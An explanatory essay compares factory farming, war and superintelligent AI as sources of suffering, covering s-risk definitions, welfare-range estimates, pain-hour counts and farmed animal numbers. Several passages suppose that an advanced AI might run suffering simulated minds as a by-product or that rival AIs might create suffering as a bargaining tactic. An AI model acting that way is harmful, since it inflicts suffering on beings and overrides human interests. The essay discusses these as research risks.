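# Comparing farming, war and superintelligent AI as sources of large-scale suffering

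## What is being compared, and what does a ranking need?

Factory farming and war cause suffering on a very large scale today. Superintelligent AI would be far more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters for shaping the world. It does not exist yet, but some researchers think it could cause more suffering than everything in history so far. People who want to reduce suffering have limited money and time, so they have to compare all three sources, even though one is hypothetical.

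A donor with $10,000 could give it to a campaign that presses egg companies to stop keeping hens in cages, an organisation that works to prevent wars, or research on how advanced AI might go catastrophically wrong. The hens exist, and the campaigners can count the companies that change their practice, but nobody can observe a war that did not happen. The AI catastrophe may never come, but if it did, its victims might outnumber all the hens that have ever lived. To compare the three, the donor first needs to know which beings can suffer, and then needs a common quantity to compare them by.

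### Sentience and suffering

A sentient being is one that can have experiences with valence, meaning that they feel good or bad to it. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, distinguishes this narrow sense from a broader one that includes any subjective experience. Some biologists have speculated that the earliest nervous systems produced a kind of contentless experience, like static on a television screen. A creature with only that kind of experience would be sentient in the broad sense, but it would add nothing to a count of suffering because nothing would feel bad to it.

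Sentience in the narrow sense does not by definition require intelligence, or a self that lasts over time. A hen can suffer in a cage without reasoning about it. An AI system might outperform every human without feeling anything, and a computer emulation of a simple animal's brain might feel a good deal despite its limited abilities. AI therefore matters to the comparison both because it might cause suffering in people and animals and because digital minds, which run on computers, might themselves suffer. Researchers can study part of this second possibility without solving the problem of consciousness. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) deals with "functional" valenced states, which play the role in a system that pain or pleasure plays in an animal, whether or not the system consciously feels them. On the view of moral status it sets out, a system needs such states to be sentient but could have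 them without being sentient.

Suffering is harder to pin down. Weary (2013), writing on suffering in animals, describes a lame dairy cow that scores 4 on a lameness scale of 1 to 5. She has an ulcer on the sole of her foot, which will persist for several weeks, and she is very probably in intense pain. Is that suffering? Some authors count any negative experience. Others add that the animal must be aware of it, or that it must be strong or long-lasting, and Weary thinks that even these conditions are not sufficient. For adding up totals the loose definition is workable, because intensity and duration enter the sum separately and a brief itch contributes almost nothing. (With enough beings, though, brief itches can add up to a large total, and some moral views do not allow that addition.)

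Philosophers also disagree about whether suffering has to be felt. Some hold that a person can suffer because something has damaged her, even if she never experiences the damage. Brady argues against them in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*. There is good reason to side with Brady when comparing suffering across species and machines, since it is unclear what would count as damage to software if the damage did not have to be felt.

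### Suffering risks

The catastrophes that worry researchers most are called suffering risks, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They cite published estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in misery, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. They think a superintelligent AI might prevent such outcomes as well as cause them.

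The idea goes back to Brian Tomasik, whose *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) argued that colonising space would probably increase total suffering, and that people who care about suffering should try to make a space-faring future good without opposing other people's hopes for one. Sotala and Gloor took up the subject at the Foundational Research Institute, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. Gloor had already written about it with David Althaus in the center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term. The Center for Reducing Suffering later joined the field. Much of the writing on s-risks comes from people connected with these two groups, many of whom hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. These ties and views don't make their claims wrong, but the claims have probably had less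 outside checking than research on farm animals or war.

Althaus and Gloor use a different threshold in the version of their essay last edited in 2019. They define an s-risk as a risk of suffering in amounts that are significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering here means the average amount across possible futures, weighted by how likely each future is, and counts only suffering that our actions could affect.

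The two definitions can conflict. If one unit is all the suffering on Earth so far, the possibility of an event that would add a thousand units is an s-risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition. But if humanity will probably spread through the galaxy, and the best forecast of future suffering is a billion units, the event would add only a millionth of that. This is hardly significant, so the possibility is not an s-risk by Althaus and Gloor's definition. The reverse can also happen. If people will almost certainly stay on Earth and cure most suffering, an event that added half a unit could be large relative to expected future suffering but far too small to meet Sotala and Gloor's definition.

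The fixed threshold seems better for comparing farming, war and AI. The relative one changes whenever the forecast does, so two people could agree on exactly what an event would do and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. The relative threshold is useful for directing attention to whatever makes up most of the suffering that someone could still prevent. The fixed version is still in use. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) explains s-risks in nearly the same words as Sotala and Gloor.

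An s-risk does not have to be a future that is bad overall under either definition. Althaus and Gloor describe a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. Only one being in ten billion is unhappy, and many people would call that future wonderful. Althaus and Gloor still count the event that created the unhappy beings as an s-risk because there are so many of them.

### Where farming, war and AI fit

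Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

An **incidental** s-risk arises when someone pursues another goal and suffering is a by-product. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate enormous numbers of minds to predict how other agents will behave, and those minds might be able to suffer. An **agential** s-risk involves intent, as when a sadistic ruler uses future technology to hurt people on a larger scale than any past tyrant could. A **natural** s-risk arises without any agent causing it. If wild animals on many planets suffer from hunger, disease and predation as they do on Earth, the total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the others, since astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, he would count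 the resulting suffering as incidental.

The suffering in factory farming is incidental. Egg producers cage hens because cages make eggs cheap, and they gain nothing from the hens' distress itself. Baumann uses farming as a small-scale model of how an s-risk could arise, but he notes in a footnote that it is not one itself, because an s-risk has to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude.

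War is partly agential, in that people torture, massacre and take revenge because they want the other side to suffer. Baumann adds that extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, tribal hatred and the wish for vengeance. It can also lead one side to threaten the worst outcome it can think of to make the other yield. But much of the suffering in war comes from pursuing another goal, as the hens' suffering does in egg production. For example, a general may starve a town by cutting a supply road to win a battle.

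Superintelligent AI could belong to either class. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes incidental routes, such as an AI that uses suffering minds as labour for its computations, and agential ones, such as rival AIs that create suffering as a tactic when they fail to reach a compromise. Baumann calls his scenarios informed guesses and allows that all of them together may be small compared with the s-risks that nobody has thought of yet.

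The categories overlap. If two states fight a war with AI weapons that neither can control, the suffering could defensibly be attributed to either war or AI. A ranking has to count it under only one heading, or both sources will look bigger than they are.

### The quantity to rank

The usual measure of a source's size is expected suffering:

expected suffering = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability × number of beings × intensity × duration)

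The probability of a harm that is happening now is close to 1, so the main task is to count the beings affected and judge how badly off they are. For a possible future catastrophe, the probability, the number of beings and the severity are all uncertain.

As an invented example, suppose a farming practice is certain to hurt one billion animals for a year, at an intensity of 1. Its expected suffering is 10^9. Suppose also that a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million would hurt 10^15 digital minds at the same intensity for a hundred years. Its expected suffering is 10^-6 × 10^15 × 100, or 10^11, a hundred times more than the farming practice. If the probability is instead one in a billion, the figure falls to 10^8, a tenth of the farming figure. The two are equal at one in a hundred million. The ranking therefore depends on the exact size of a very small probability, and events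 without precedent have no track record that would settle it. Baumann mentions the same difficulty when he notes that work on s-risks lacks clear feedback.

The comparison also depends on the time window, because the farming figure covers a single year. If the practice continues at the same level for a century, its total is 10^11, the same as the figure for the catastrophe at a probability of one in a million. Comparing a yearly harm with a lasting one therefore also requires a forecast of how long the yearly harm will continue.

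A less obvious mistake is to estimate each term separately and multiply the averages. Suppose two futures of the same length are equally likely. In one, 10 beings suffer at intensity 1, and in the other, 1,000 beings suffer at intensity 10. The expected total is half of 10 plus half of 10,000, which is 5,005. Multiplying the average number of beings, 505, by the average intensity, 5.5, gives only about 2,800. This method gives too low a figure whenever the worst futures are bad in several respects at once. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* gives a reason to expect this for s-risks: the conditions that make them more likely or more severe probably compound one another, so the worst cases occur where several coincide.

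The formula leaves out happiness, treats suffering that is twice as intense as twice as bad, and assumes that one intensity scale can cover a hen, a soldier and a computer program. All three choices can be disputed.

### Ranking sources and ranking actions

Even a perfect ranking of sources would not tell the donor where to send her $10,000. Baumann's typology includes the extreme example of parts of the universe so distant that nothing we do can affect them. (He sets aside an exception that some theories of rational choice allow.) Those regions might contain more suffering than anywhere else, but spending money to reduce it would be useless.

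People who compare charitable causes usually look at three properties. Scale is the size of the problem, here its expected suffering. Tractability is how much the problem yields to extra effort, and neglectedness is how little effort it receives now. They fit together like this:

suffering prevented per extra dollar = (total suffering at stake) × (share removed by a 1% increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per dollar)

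The last term accounts for neglectedness, because the same gift is a larger proportional increase for a small field than for a big one.

Suppose AI is a hundred times larger than caged hens as a source of expected suffering and ten times as neglected, which gives AI research a thousandfold advantage. If a 1% increase in effort would remove a share of the AI problem ten thousand times smaller than the share it would remove of the hen problem, the hen campaign still comes out ten times better. These numbers are invented too, and a different guess about tractability could reverse the result.

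Sotala and Gloor build this into their conditions for taking any risk seriously. The outcome must be severe and probable enough, and work must be able to make it less likely or less bad. The first two conditions describe the source, while the third concerns what people can do about it. The case for s-risk research has the least support on the third. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that steering away from the worst futures is more tractable than bringing about a wonderful one, because a wonderful future is a narrow target and the worst futures only have to be missed. This seems reasonable, but it compares two ways of improving the distant future and doesn't show whether either is better than getting hens out of cages.

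Neglectedness is also easy to misjudge. Few people work on s-risks by name, which suggests that some of the best opportunities are still open. But DiGiovanni points out that reducing political polarisation might lower s-risks, and many people already work on that for other reasons. That part of the problem therefore gets more attention than a list of s-risk organisations would suggest.

An action can also do harm, in which case its tractability is in effect negative. Knutsson stresses that measures against one risk can increase another, and that money spent on one is not available for the rest. An action can also reduce several risks at once. Conflict is one of the conditions that make s-risks more likely, so a project that prevents a war spares people now and may also reduce the expected suffering from AI. The donor has to add up each action's effects on every source of suffering, and a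 ranking of the sources doesn't give her that total.

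## How can suffering be measured across humans, animals and digital minds?

The donor can count hens, but calculating expected suffering also requires a figure for how intensely they suffer, which no instrument measures. Welfare scientists rely on signs such as stress hormones, limping, and how hard an animal will try to escape something. Browning's *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains why such signs cannot settle comparisons between individuals. If one hen releases twice as much stress hormone as another, she may feel worse, or her body may release more hormone for the same feeling. Comparing a hen with a shrimp is even harder because their bodies have less in common.

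Fischer, a philosopher who works on comparisons between species, points out that the grades inspectors give farms rank conditions but don't measure the differences between them. A farm with a B is better than a farm with a C, but nobody has specified how much better, so a donor can't multiply the difference by a number of hens.

A donor needs two kinds of figure, and two research groups have built scales for them whose values can be multiplied. Rethink Priorities estimates how intense an animal's feelings can get compared with a human's. Welfare Footprint counts the hours an animal spends in pain of different intensities.

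### Welfare ranges

A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst a being can feel, relative to a human's. If a human's welfare can run from -50 to 50 and a hen's from -5 to 5, the hen's range is 10% of the human's. Rethink Priorities estimated ranges for 11 farmed species between 2021 and 2022. Its researchers assumed that only good and bad experiences make a life go well or badly (hedonism), and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

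The first step was to estimate the probability that each species is sentient. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* starts from estimates that three researchers made in 2019 and adjusts them using evidence about behaviour. This evidence is hard to interpret because humans do many clever things unconsciously. For example, people can learn associations without being aware of it, so a fly's ability to associate a smell with a shock is weak evidence that it is sentient. The calculation therefore compares the number of relevant traits each animal shows with the number shown by unconscious processes in humans. It raises the animal's probability if its count is higher and reduces it if its count is lower. An exponent of ¼ in the formula keeps the adjustments small, though Duffy says ½ or ⅙ would have been equally justified.

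The median probability of sentience was 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens and 0.33 for both carp and salmon. The fish figures are weakly supported because the 2019 estimates didn't include carp or salmon. The team started both from its figures for crabs, and the behavioural evidence raised salmon only from 0.31 to 0.33. Anyone who thinks a salmon is more likely to be sentient than a crab has reason to use a higher figure. Shrimp had no sentience study, and the team gave them the crabs' starting figures unchanged.

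The researchers next estimated how wide each animal's range is if it is sentient. They assumed that good and bad feelings evolved to help animals learn and make decisions, and looked for traits connected with those functions, such as parental care and reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to bring a reward and switch to another. Reviewers graded the evidence for each trait from "likely no" to "likely yes", and the researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each species. A trait graded "likely yes" had a 75% to 100% chance of being present in any one simulation. A trait that nobody had studied counted as absent.

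The team then used eight models to turn the traits into a score, which they divided by the score of a human who has every trait. The simplest kind of model adds up the traits, while another cubes the total, which widens the gap between humans and animals. One formula divides the traits connected with feeling by those connected with thinking, so an animal with a simpler mind can be rated as having stronger feelings. The researchers also allowed a 28% chance that the speed of an animal's vision reflects the speed of its experience, which favours animals that see faster than people. They gave equal weight to the eight models and a ninth that uses only the number of neurons, then multiplied the result by the probability of sentience.

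The published results are:

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The chicken's 0.332 compares how strong a chicken's feelings can be at a given moment with how strong a human's can be, after a discount for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It does not mean that one person is worth three chickens, since humans also live much longer. Rethink Priorities shows how the figures could be used in an example with round numbers. Suppose a hen's welfare range is 10% of a human's, and a hen is half as badly off as she could be in a cage and a quarter as badly off outside one. Moving one hen out of a cage for a year would then prevent the equivalent of 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025, lost years of healthy human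 life, so moving forty hens would prevent the loss of one healthy year. With the published median of 0.332, it would take about twelve hens. The result depends as much on the assumed half and quarter as on the welfare range.

Expected suffering is an average over all the possibilities, so the mean is the right figure to use, not the median. The choice hardly matters for chickens, since Duffy gives a mean of 0.326 and a median of 0.327. For shrimp, the mean is 0.19 and the median is 0.029. In most of the simulations, shrimp feel little or nothing, but in a few they feel as strongly as a person, and those few raise the mean. A chicken counts for eleven times as much as a shrimp if we use the medians but less than twice as much if we use the means, a difference that could change whether a donor chooses to help hens or shrimp.

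A welfare range includes happiness as well as suffering, so comparing suffering requires knowing how much of the range lies below zero. If a hen's range of 10 runs from -9 to 1 instead of from -5 to 5, her worst state is nearly twice as bad, although the range is the same size. In their example, the researchers simply assumed that the range was symmetric around zero.

Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders. Its researchers are only 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates they studied are within a factor of ten of each other, even assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient. They suspect that fish score lower than chickens mainly because fewer people have studied fish.

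Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, thinks that many people trust the figures too much. For example, shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although a bonobo's social life is surely far more complex. If the researchers had used 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen, humans would probably have scored further above other animals, because cleverer animals have a greater number of narrow abilities. Other experts would also have chosen different traits, models and weights. A reply from the project's side accepts these limitations. The researchers had already argued that a sceptic might reasonably cut the estimates by 25% to 50% because so many studies are missing, but not by 90% or 99%. That seems a fair answer to the problem of missing data, but it is less convincing against the objection that a list of traits may not measure the intensity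 of feeling at all.

### The dispute over neuron counts

Some people would rather count neurons, because estimates exist for almost any species and feeling pain presumably takes some minimum amount of processing. By Duffy's figures, a chicken has 0.24% as many neurons as a human, and a shrimp about one millionth as many. The choice of measure greatly affects the result. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that about 24 billion chickens are alive on farms. At a welfare range of 0.332, their total capacity for suffering at any moment is about that of 8 billion people. If the range is proportional to neurons, it is about that of 59 million people.

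But many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. Brobin notes that a brain uses some of them for tasks like arithmetic. Neurons also differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score badly on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even make pain easier to bear, since a person at the dentist knows the drilling will stop and an animal wouldn't.

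These are good arguments against strict proportion, but they don't rule out a weaker relationship. A commenter on Brobin's essay found that the neuron ratio raised to the power 0.188 comes close to the welfare ranges in a later book by Fischer, which revises the original estimates. That exponent gives a chicken about 0.32 and a shrimp about 0.07. The fit doesn't show that neurons produce feeling, because the project counted many cognitive abilities, and animals may need more neurons to have more of them.

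The ninth model, which is based on neuron counts, also explains why the published intervals start so low. It has one ninth of the total weight, about 11%, so it produces almost all of the lowest 5% of results. Including it lowers the pig's 5th percentile from 0.199 to 0.005, which is the ratio of a pig's neurons to a human's, but barely changes the medians.

Suppose the donor is evenly split between the two approaches, so she thinks a hen's welfare range is equally likely to be 0.368 of a human's (Duffy's mean without neuron counts) or 0.0024. The average is about 0.185, so one human equals about five hens. But if she takes the hen as her unit instead, a human is worth either 2.7 hens or about 410, and the average is 206. The same beliefs give two exchange rates about forty times apart, which philosophers call the two-envelopes problem. Anyone who uses an average welfare range has chosen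 the human as the unit, often without noticing. That choice seems more natural, since people know their own pain at first hand and the doubt is about the hen.

### Counting hours in pain

Welfare Footprint starts from what happens to an animal over its life. Its researchers sort pain, by which they mean any negative feeling, into four levels according to how much it disrupts behaviour:

- **Annoying** pain is easy to ignore most of the time, and the animal carries on as usual.
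- **Hurtful** pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. A hen still eats and forages, but she no longer dustbathes for pleasure.
- **Disabling** pain overrides nearly everything else and rules out any enjoyment.
- **Excruciating** pain is unbearable even for a few seconds. Scalding is an example.

For each harm, such as a broken keel bone or an infection, the researchers estimate how long the pain lasts at each level of intensity and multiply by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain and affects 70% of a flock, the average is 7 hours per hen. Adding up the harms gives the total for an average hen, which may not match the experience of any individual hen.

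They applied this to hens in conventional cages, which give each bird less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper, and to hens in cage-free aviaries. Over her laying life, a hen in an aviary is spared 4,645 hours of annoying pain, 2,313 of hurtful pain and 275 of disabling pain, according to *Welfare Footprint Project*. *Improving hen welfare* lists the same savings as percentages, so it is possible to work back to approximate totals:

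| Level of pain | Conventional cage | Aviary | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annoying | 6,730 hours | 2,090 hours | 4,645 hours |
| Hurtful | 4,060 hours | 1,750 hours | 2,313 hours |
| Disabling | 430 hours | 155 hours | 275 hours |
| Excruciating | 3 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 36 seconds |

The aviary is better at every level of pain, so the donor can rank the two systems without deciding how much worse one level is than another. Our World in Data's *Do better cages or cage-free environments really improve the lives of hens* attributes excruciating pain to fractures during transport and to infections that turn into sepsis. Neither depends much on the cage, so it makes sense that the two systems differ little at that level.

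The totals for a caged hen add up to more than 11,000 hours of pain. The researchers counted only the 16 hours a day when hens are awake, which is at most 6,720 hours over a laying phase of 40 to 60 weeks, so the pains must overlap. If a hen has a fracture and also cannot forage, the same hour is counted twice. Two pains at once are probably worse than one, but it isn't obvious that they are twice as bad.

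The method's main weakness is that someone has to decide which level a harm belongs to. Much of the reduction in disabling pain appears to depend on the judgement that a hen with no nest to lay in can be as badly off as one with a serious fracture. The figures for furnished cages, which add a nest, perches and a little more space, support this. *Welfare Footprint Project* lists reductions of 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of annoying pain for moving from a furnished cage to an aviary, but no reduction in disabling pain. A reader who thinks a hen without a nest is only in hurtful pain should therefore expect a much smaller benefit from leaving a conventional cage. However, the researchers left out many lesser harms and regard their totals as minimums.

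Welfare Footprint's pain levels are harder to assign to animals that are less like us. Rethink Priorities' *Quantifying and prioritizing shrimp welfare threats* used these levels to estimate the pain that 18 threats cause farmed shrimp. But one of the listed signs of excruciating pain is loud screaming, which shrimp cannot do.

### How much worse is extreme pain?

To compare caged hens with victims of burns or torture, the donor has to put the four levels of pain on one scale. Everyone agrees that an hour of excruciating pain is worse than an hour of hurtful pain, but it is much less clear whether it is ten or a hundred thousand times worse.

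There is some evidence that excruciating pain is many times worse than milder pain. People go to work with hurtful pain, whereas Welfare Footprint places excruciating pain at the point where many people would rather die than endure it. Someone who would give up years of ordinary life to avoid an hour of such pain treats it as thousands of times worse than ordinary discomfort. But these choices are hard to turn into a ratio, because people in agony may be willing to give up anything to make it stop, and people who are comfortable may not remember or imagine it well.

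Direct surveys are small. Ambitious Impact, an organisation that helps people start charities, uses weights based partly on answers from 77 people, many with ties to the effective altruism movement. Few of them probably live with chronic pain. Surveying patients who regularly have disabling pain would be better, but it still would not show whether hens feel the same differences.

The estimate of the caged hen's suffering depends heavily on how pain intensities are weighted. If an hour of annoying pain counts as 0.1, hurtful pain as 1 and disabling pain as 10, her 4,060 hours of hurtful pain and 430 hours of disabling pain contribute almost equally, at 4,060 and 4,300. At least one writer on animal welfare counts an hour of excruciating pain as 100,000. At that weight, her three minutes of excruciating pain contribute 5,000 and become the largest part of her total. Moving her to an aviary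 barely shortens those three minutes, so the share of her weighted pain that the move prevents drops from about 61% to about 47%.

Now suppose the donor can either move one hen from a furnished cage to an aviary or spare 200 hens their three minutes of excruciating pain. The first option saves 1,410 hours of hurtful pain and 4,065 hours of annoying pain, which comes to about 1,817 weighted hours. The second saves ten hours of excruciating pain. If that pain is 10 times as bad as hurtful pain, the second option is worth 100, and the aviary is about eighteen times better. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the second option is worth 10,000 and comes out more than five times better. The order switches at a weight of about 182, and the surveys are nowhere near precise enough to say which side of that the truth is on. (On some moral views no amount of mild pain can outweigh extreme pain, and then no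 finite weight will do.)

Large weights are also hard to reconcile with welfare ranges. In the example with forty hens, Rethink Priorities sets the top of the human range at the welfare of an average healthy person and the bottom equally far below zero. If hurtful pain is about as bad as healthy life is good, then hurtful pain is at the bottom and excruciating pain is far off the scale. If excruciating pain is at the bottom, a hen in constant hurtful pain is only a tiny fraction of the way down, rather than halfway. To combine the two methods, the donor has to assume that each level of pain sits at the same relative point in every species' range, which neither group has shown.

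### Digital minds

Even estimates of the probability that a computer program is sentient rest on little evidence. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying disagreement. Some philosophers accept substrate neutrality, the view that a being can be conscious whatever it is made of. Others think that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs neurons or a metabolism. On the strict version of that view, the probability that a digital mind is conscious is zero, whatever the program does.

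For a particular AI system, the donor therefore has to multiply the chance that computers can be conscious at all, the chance that this system is conscious if they can be, and the chance that its experiences feel good or bad if it has any. If she puts these at 50%, 10% and 50%, the result is 2.5%. Someone whose figures are each five times lower gets 0.02%, which is 125 times lower, although the two might describe their views in similar words.

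*Rethink Priorities 2025 results, 2026 plans, and funding needs* describes a Digital Consciousness Model that combines several theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and a first systematic estimate of how many digital minds there might be by 2050. Such a model can show which theory most affects the result, but researchers must still judge how much weight to give each theory, because the model can't establish which one is right. Surveys of experts, which Fernandez and colleagues recommend, have the same limit. They can show how widely opinions vary, but there is no reliable test of consciousness in AI to check the answers against.

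Even with a good estimate of the probability that an AI system is sentient, the donor would lack a welfare range for it. The method for animals starts from what feelings evolved to do, but language models did not evolve. They learned from human writing, which is full of complaints about pain, so they can produce such complaints whether or not they feel anything. The donor could use a figure for crabs as an estimate for shrimp, but an AI system has no relatives whose sentience is better understood. The work on functional states in *Do bots feel bad?* could show that a state in an AI system plays the role of pain, but not how much that state hurts or whether it hurts at all.

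The intensity of suffering in digital minds has no obvious upper limit. Evolution presumably kept animal pain within bounds that let animals survive, but nothing guarantees that software would have the same bounds. A program that runs a hundred times as fast as a brain might have a hundred years of experience in one calendar year, or its speed might make no difference to how long its experiences feel. It is also unclear whether a thousand copies of one program, all doing the same computation, would count as a thousand minds or one.

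People who agree that a being might be sentient still disagree about its welfare range. In the discussion of *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point*, one side holds that if we know only that a being might be sentient, there is a reasonable chance that its range is similar to ours. The other side thinks that without evidence about the range, we have no basis for a figure that could guide action. The argument is about small animals, but it applies more strongly to software, for which there is less evidence of every kind. Research on the question has barely started. *Metabolic rate and welfare of animal populations* reports its author's commitment of $2,000 for Rethink Priorities to scope out projects on how the welfare of different organisms and digital systems compares with that of humans.

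### One year of pain in four beings

The methods can be put together in a single calculation. Take one human, one hen, one shrimp and one digital mind, and suppose that each has the pain that a hen has in a conventional cage, where the laying phase lasts about a year. That is 6,730 annoying hours, 4,060 hurtful hours and 430 disabling hours. With weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, the total is 673 + 4,060 + 4,300, or about 9,000 weighted hours. (The three minutes of excruciating pain would add only 50 hours at a weight of 1,000, so they are left out.)

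The last step is to multiply by each being's welfare range, adjusted for the chance that it is sentient. There is no estimate to use for the digital mind, so the table uses invented figures of a 1% chance of sentience and a welfare range equal to a human's.

| One being for one year | Using median ranges | Using mean ranges | Using neuron counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
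| Hen | 3,000 | 2,900 | 22 |
| Shrimp | 280 | 1,700 | 0.009 |
| Digital mind (invented) | 90 | 90 | no figure |

Raising the weight of disabling pain from 10 to 1,000 would multiply every figure by about 48. The order would stay the same only because this example gives all four beings the same hours of pain, whereas those hours differ among real hens, shrimp and people.

The digital mind's figure of 90 is very uncertain. If the mind's range were a thousandth of a human's, the figure would be 0.09. If the mind ran a hundred times as fast as a brain and felt every moment, the figure for one calendar year would be 9,000, the same as the human's.

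## How much suffering do farming and fishing cause?

Using the median welfare range, one hen's year in a cage came to about 3,000 weighted hours. To extend this estimate to all farming and fishing, the donor needs to know how many animals there are, how long they live and what happens to them.

### How many animals

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The great majority were chickens, followed by 4.2 billion ducks. The total leaves out animals that die before slaughter and male chicks that the egg industry kills because they will never lay eggs. 80,000 Hours estimates that the industry kills 3 to 9 billion of these chicks a year.

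Figures for aquatic animals are much rougher, because the FAO reports fish by weight. Researchers divide the tonnage of each species by an estimate of what one animal weighs, so an estimate of half the true weight doubles the count. Fishcount estimates that 133 billion farmed fish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. Using the same method, it estimates that crews caught an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year between 2000 and 2019, excluding fish thrown back dead or caught illegally. More than half of the fish caught in 2010 became fishmeal and oil, much of which feeds farmed animals, so part of the harm done by fishing could fairly be attributed to farming.

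*Shrimp* (Romero Waldhorn and Autric, 2022) estimates that fishing boats catch another 25 trillion wild shrimp a year, though the figure could be from 6.5 to 66 trillion. About three quarters belong to one species that is rarely more than 2 centimetres long and that people crush into shrimp paste.

The table combines these figures with Rethink Priorities' estimates for broilers (chickens bred for meat), farmed fish and insects, and 80,000 Hours' estimates for pigs and cattle. Ranges are in brackets.

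| Group | Killed per year | Alive at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 0.3 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Pigs | 1.5 billion | 1 billion |
| Broilers | 76 billion | 10 billion |
| Farmed fish | 134 billion (86–181) | 223 billion (180–265) |
| Farmed shrimp | 440 billion (300–620) | 230 billion (150–370) |
| Farmed insects (two kinds) | 472 billion (51–2,600) | 38 billion (4–255) |
| Wild-caught fish | 1,100–2,200 billion | – |
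| Wild-caught shrimp | 25,000 billion (6,500–66,000) | – |

The two columns rank the animals differently because the number alive at one time is roughly the number that die each year multiplied by their average lifespan in years. Farmers kill five times as many pigs as cattle, but cattle live so much longer that more of them are alive on any given day. Insects rank first among farmed animals by number slaughtered but third by population, because a farmed insect lives for about a month. Fewer fish than shrimp die each year, but fish live longer, so nearly as many are alive at one time.

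The number of animals alive at any time is the right measure for ongoing harms, such as crowding or a sore leg. If ten billion broilers are alive at any time, they live a total of ten billion years every calendar year. For a harm that happens once, such as a botched slaughter, the right measure is the number killed. Wild-caught animals have no entry in the last column because people cause only their capture and death, not the life before it.

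Some of these figures are less certain than their ranges suggest. 80,000 Hours puts the number of farmed fish alive at 100 to 180 billion, which barely overlaps with Rethink Priorities' range. Rethink Priorities had no species-specific data on harvest age or death rates for 92% of fish species (22% of production by weight), so it used the median of the other species. The insect figures cover only black soldier flies and mealworms. Older estimates that include crickets reach about a trillion insects killed a year.

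Multiplying population by median welfare range gave farmed chickens the capacity for suffering of about 8 billion people. The same calculation gives farmed fish the capacity of 12 to 20 billion people (depending on whether they resemble salmon or carp), shrimp 7 billion and pigs half a billion. Using the mean welfare range for shrimp instead of the median raises their figure to 44 billion, the most of the four groups. Based on neuron counts alone, all the world's farmed shrimp would have the capacity of about 230,000 people. How much the animals actually suffer within that capacity depends on how farmers treat them.

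### What the animals go through

Broilers now reach slaughter weight in 35 to 45 days, compared with 16 weeks in the 1950s, according to *EU broiler chicken welfare*, a campaign document from the Better Chicken Commitment. Their legs and hearts don't keep up with this growth. Many go lame, and in some, fluid builds up in the abdomen and makes breathing difficult. They stand and lie in their own waste, which burns their feet and legs. Necrotic enteritis, a common bacterial infection, destroys the small intestine over three or four days. At the slaughterhouse, workers often hang the birds upside down by the legs, and some birds are still alive when they reach the scalding water.

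Welfare Footprint's *The Better Chicken Commitment* calculates that switching to a slower-growing breed and meeting the commitment's other standards would spare each bird at least 33 hours of disabling pain, 79 hours of hurtful pain and 25 seconds of excruciating pain. Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* gives these reductions as 67%, 25% and 80%. Together, the figures imply that an ordinary broiler experiences about 50 hours of disabling pain, 320 hours of hurtful pain and half a minute of excruciating pain. The estimate for hurtful pain is the least certain. Welfare Footprint's range for the hours saved runs from -99 to 260, so slower-growing birds, which also live longer, might experience more hurtful pain than ordinary broilers.

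A broiler's 50 hours of disabling pain over six weeks average a little over an hour a day. A caged hen's 430 hours, spread over 40 to 60 weeks of laying, average between one and one and a half hours a day. The yearly totals are similar too. Broilers endure nearly 4 trillion hours of disabling pain a year, and the 7 to 10 billion laying hens that 80,000 Hours counts as alive would endure 3 to 4 trillion if they all lived in conventional cages. Slaughter counts alone therefore greatly understate the egg industry's share of this pain.

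Caged hens' worst problems, such as having no nest, last for months. Laying drains calcium from their bones, so the keel bone often breaks. Outside Europe, some farmers withdraw food and leave the lights on for 24 hours a day to make hens moult and start laying again. Hens in cage-free barns have more room, but their bones still break and they peck one another, sometimes to the point of cannibalism. Many farms therefore cut off the tip of the beak with a hot blade.

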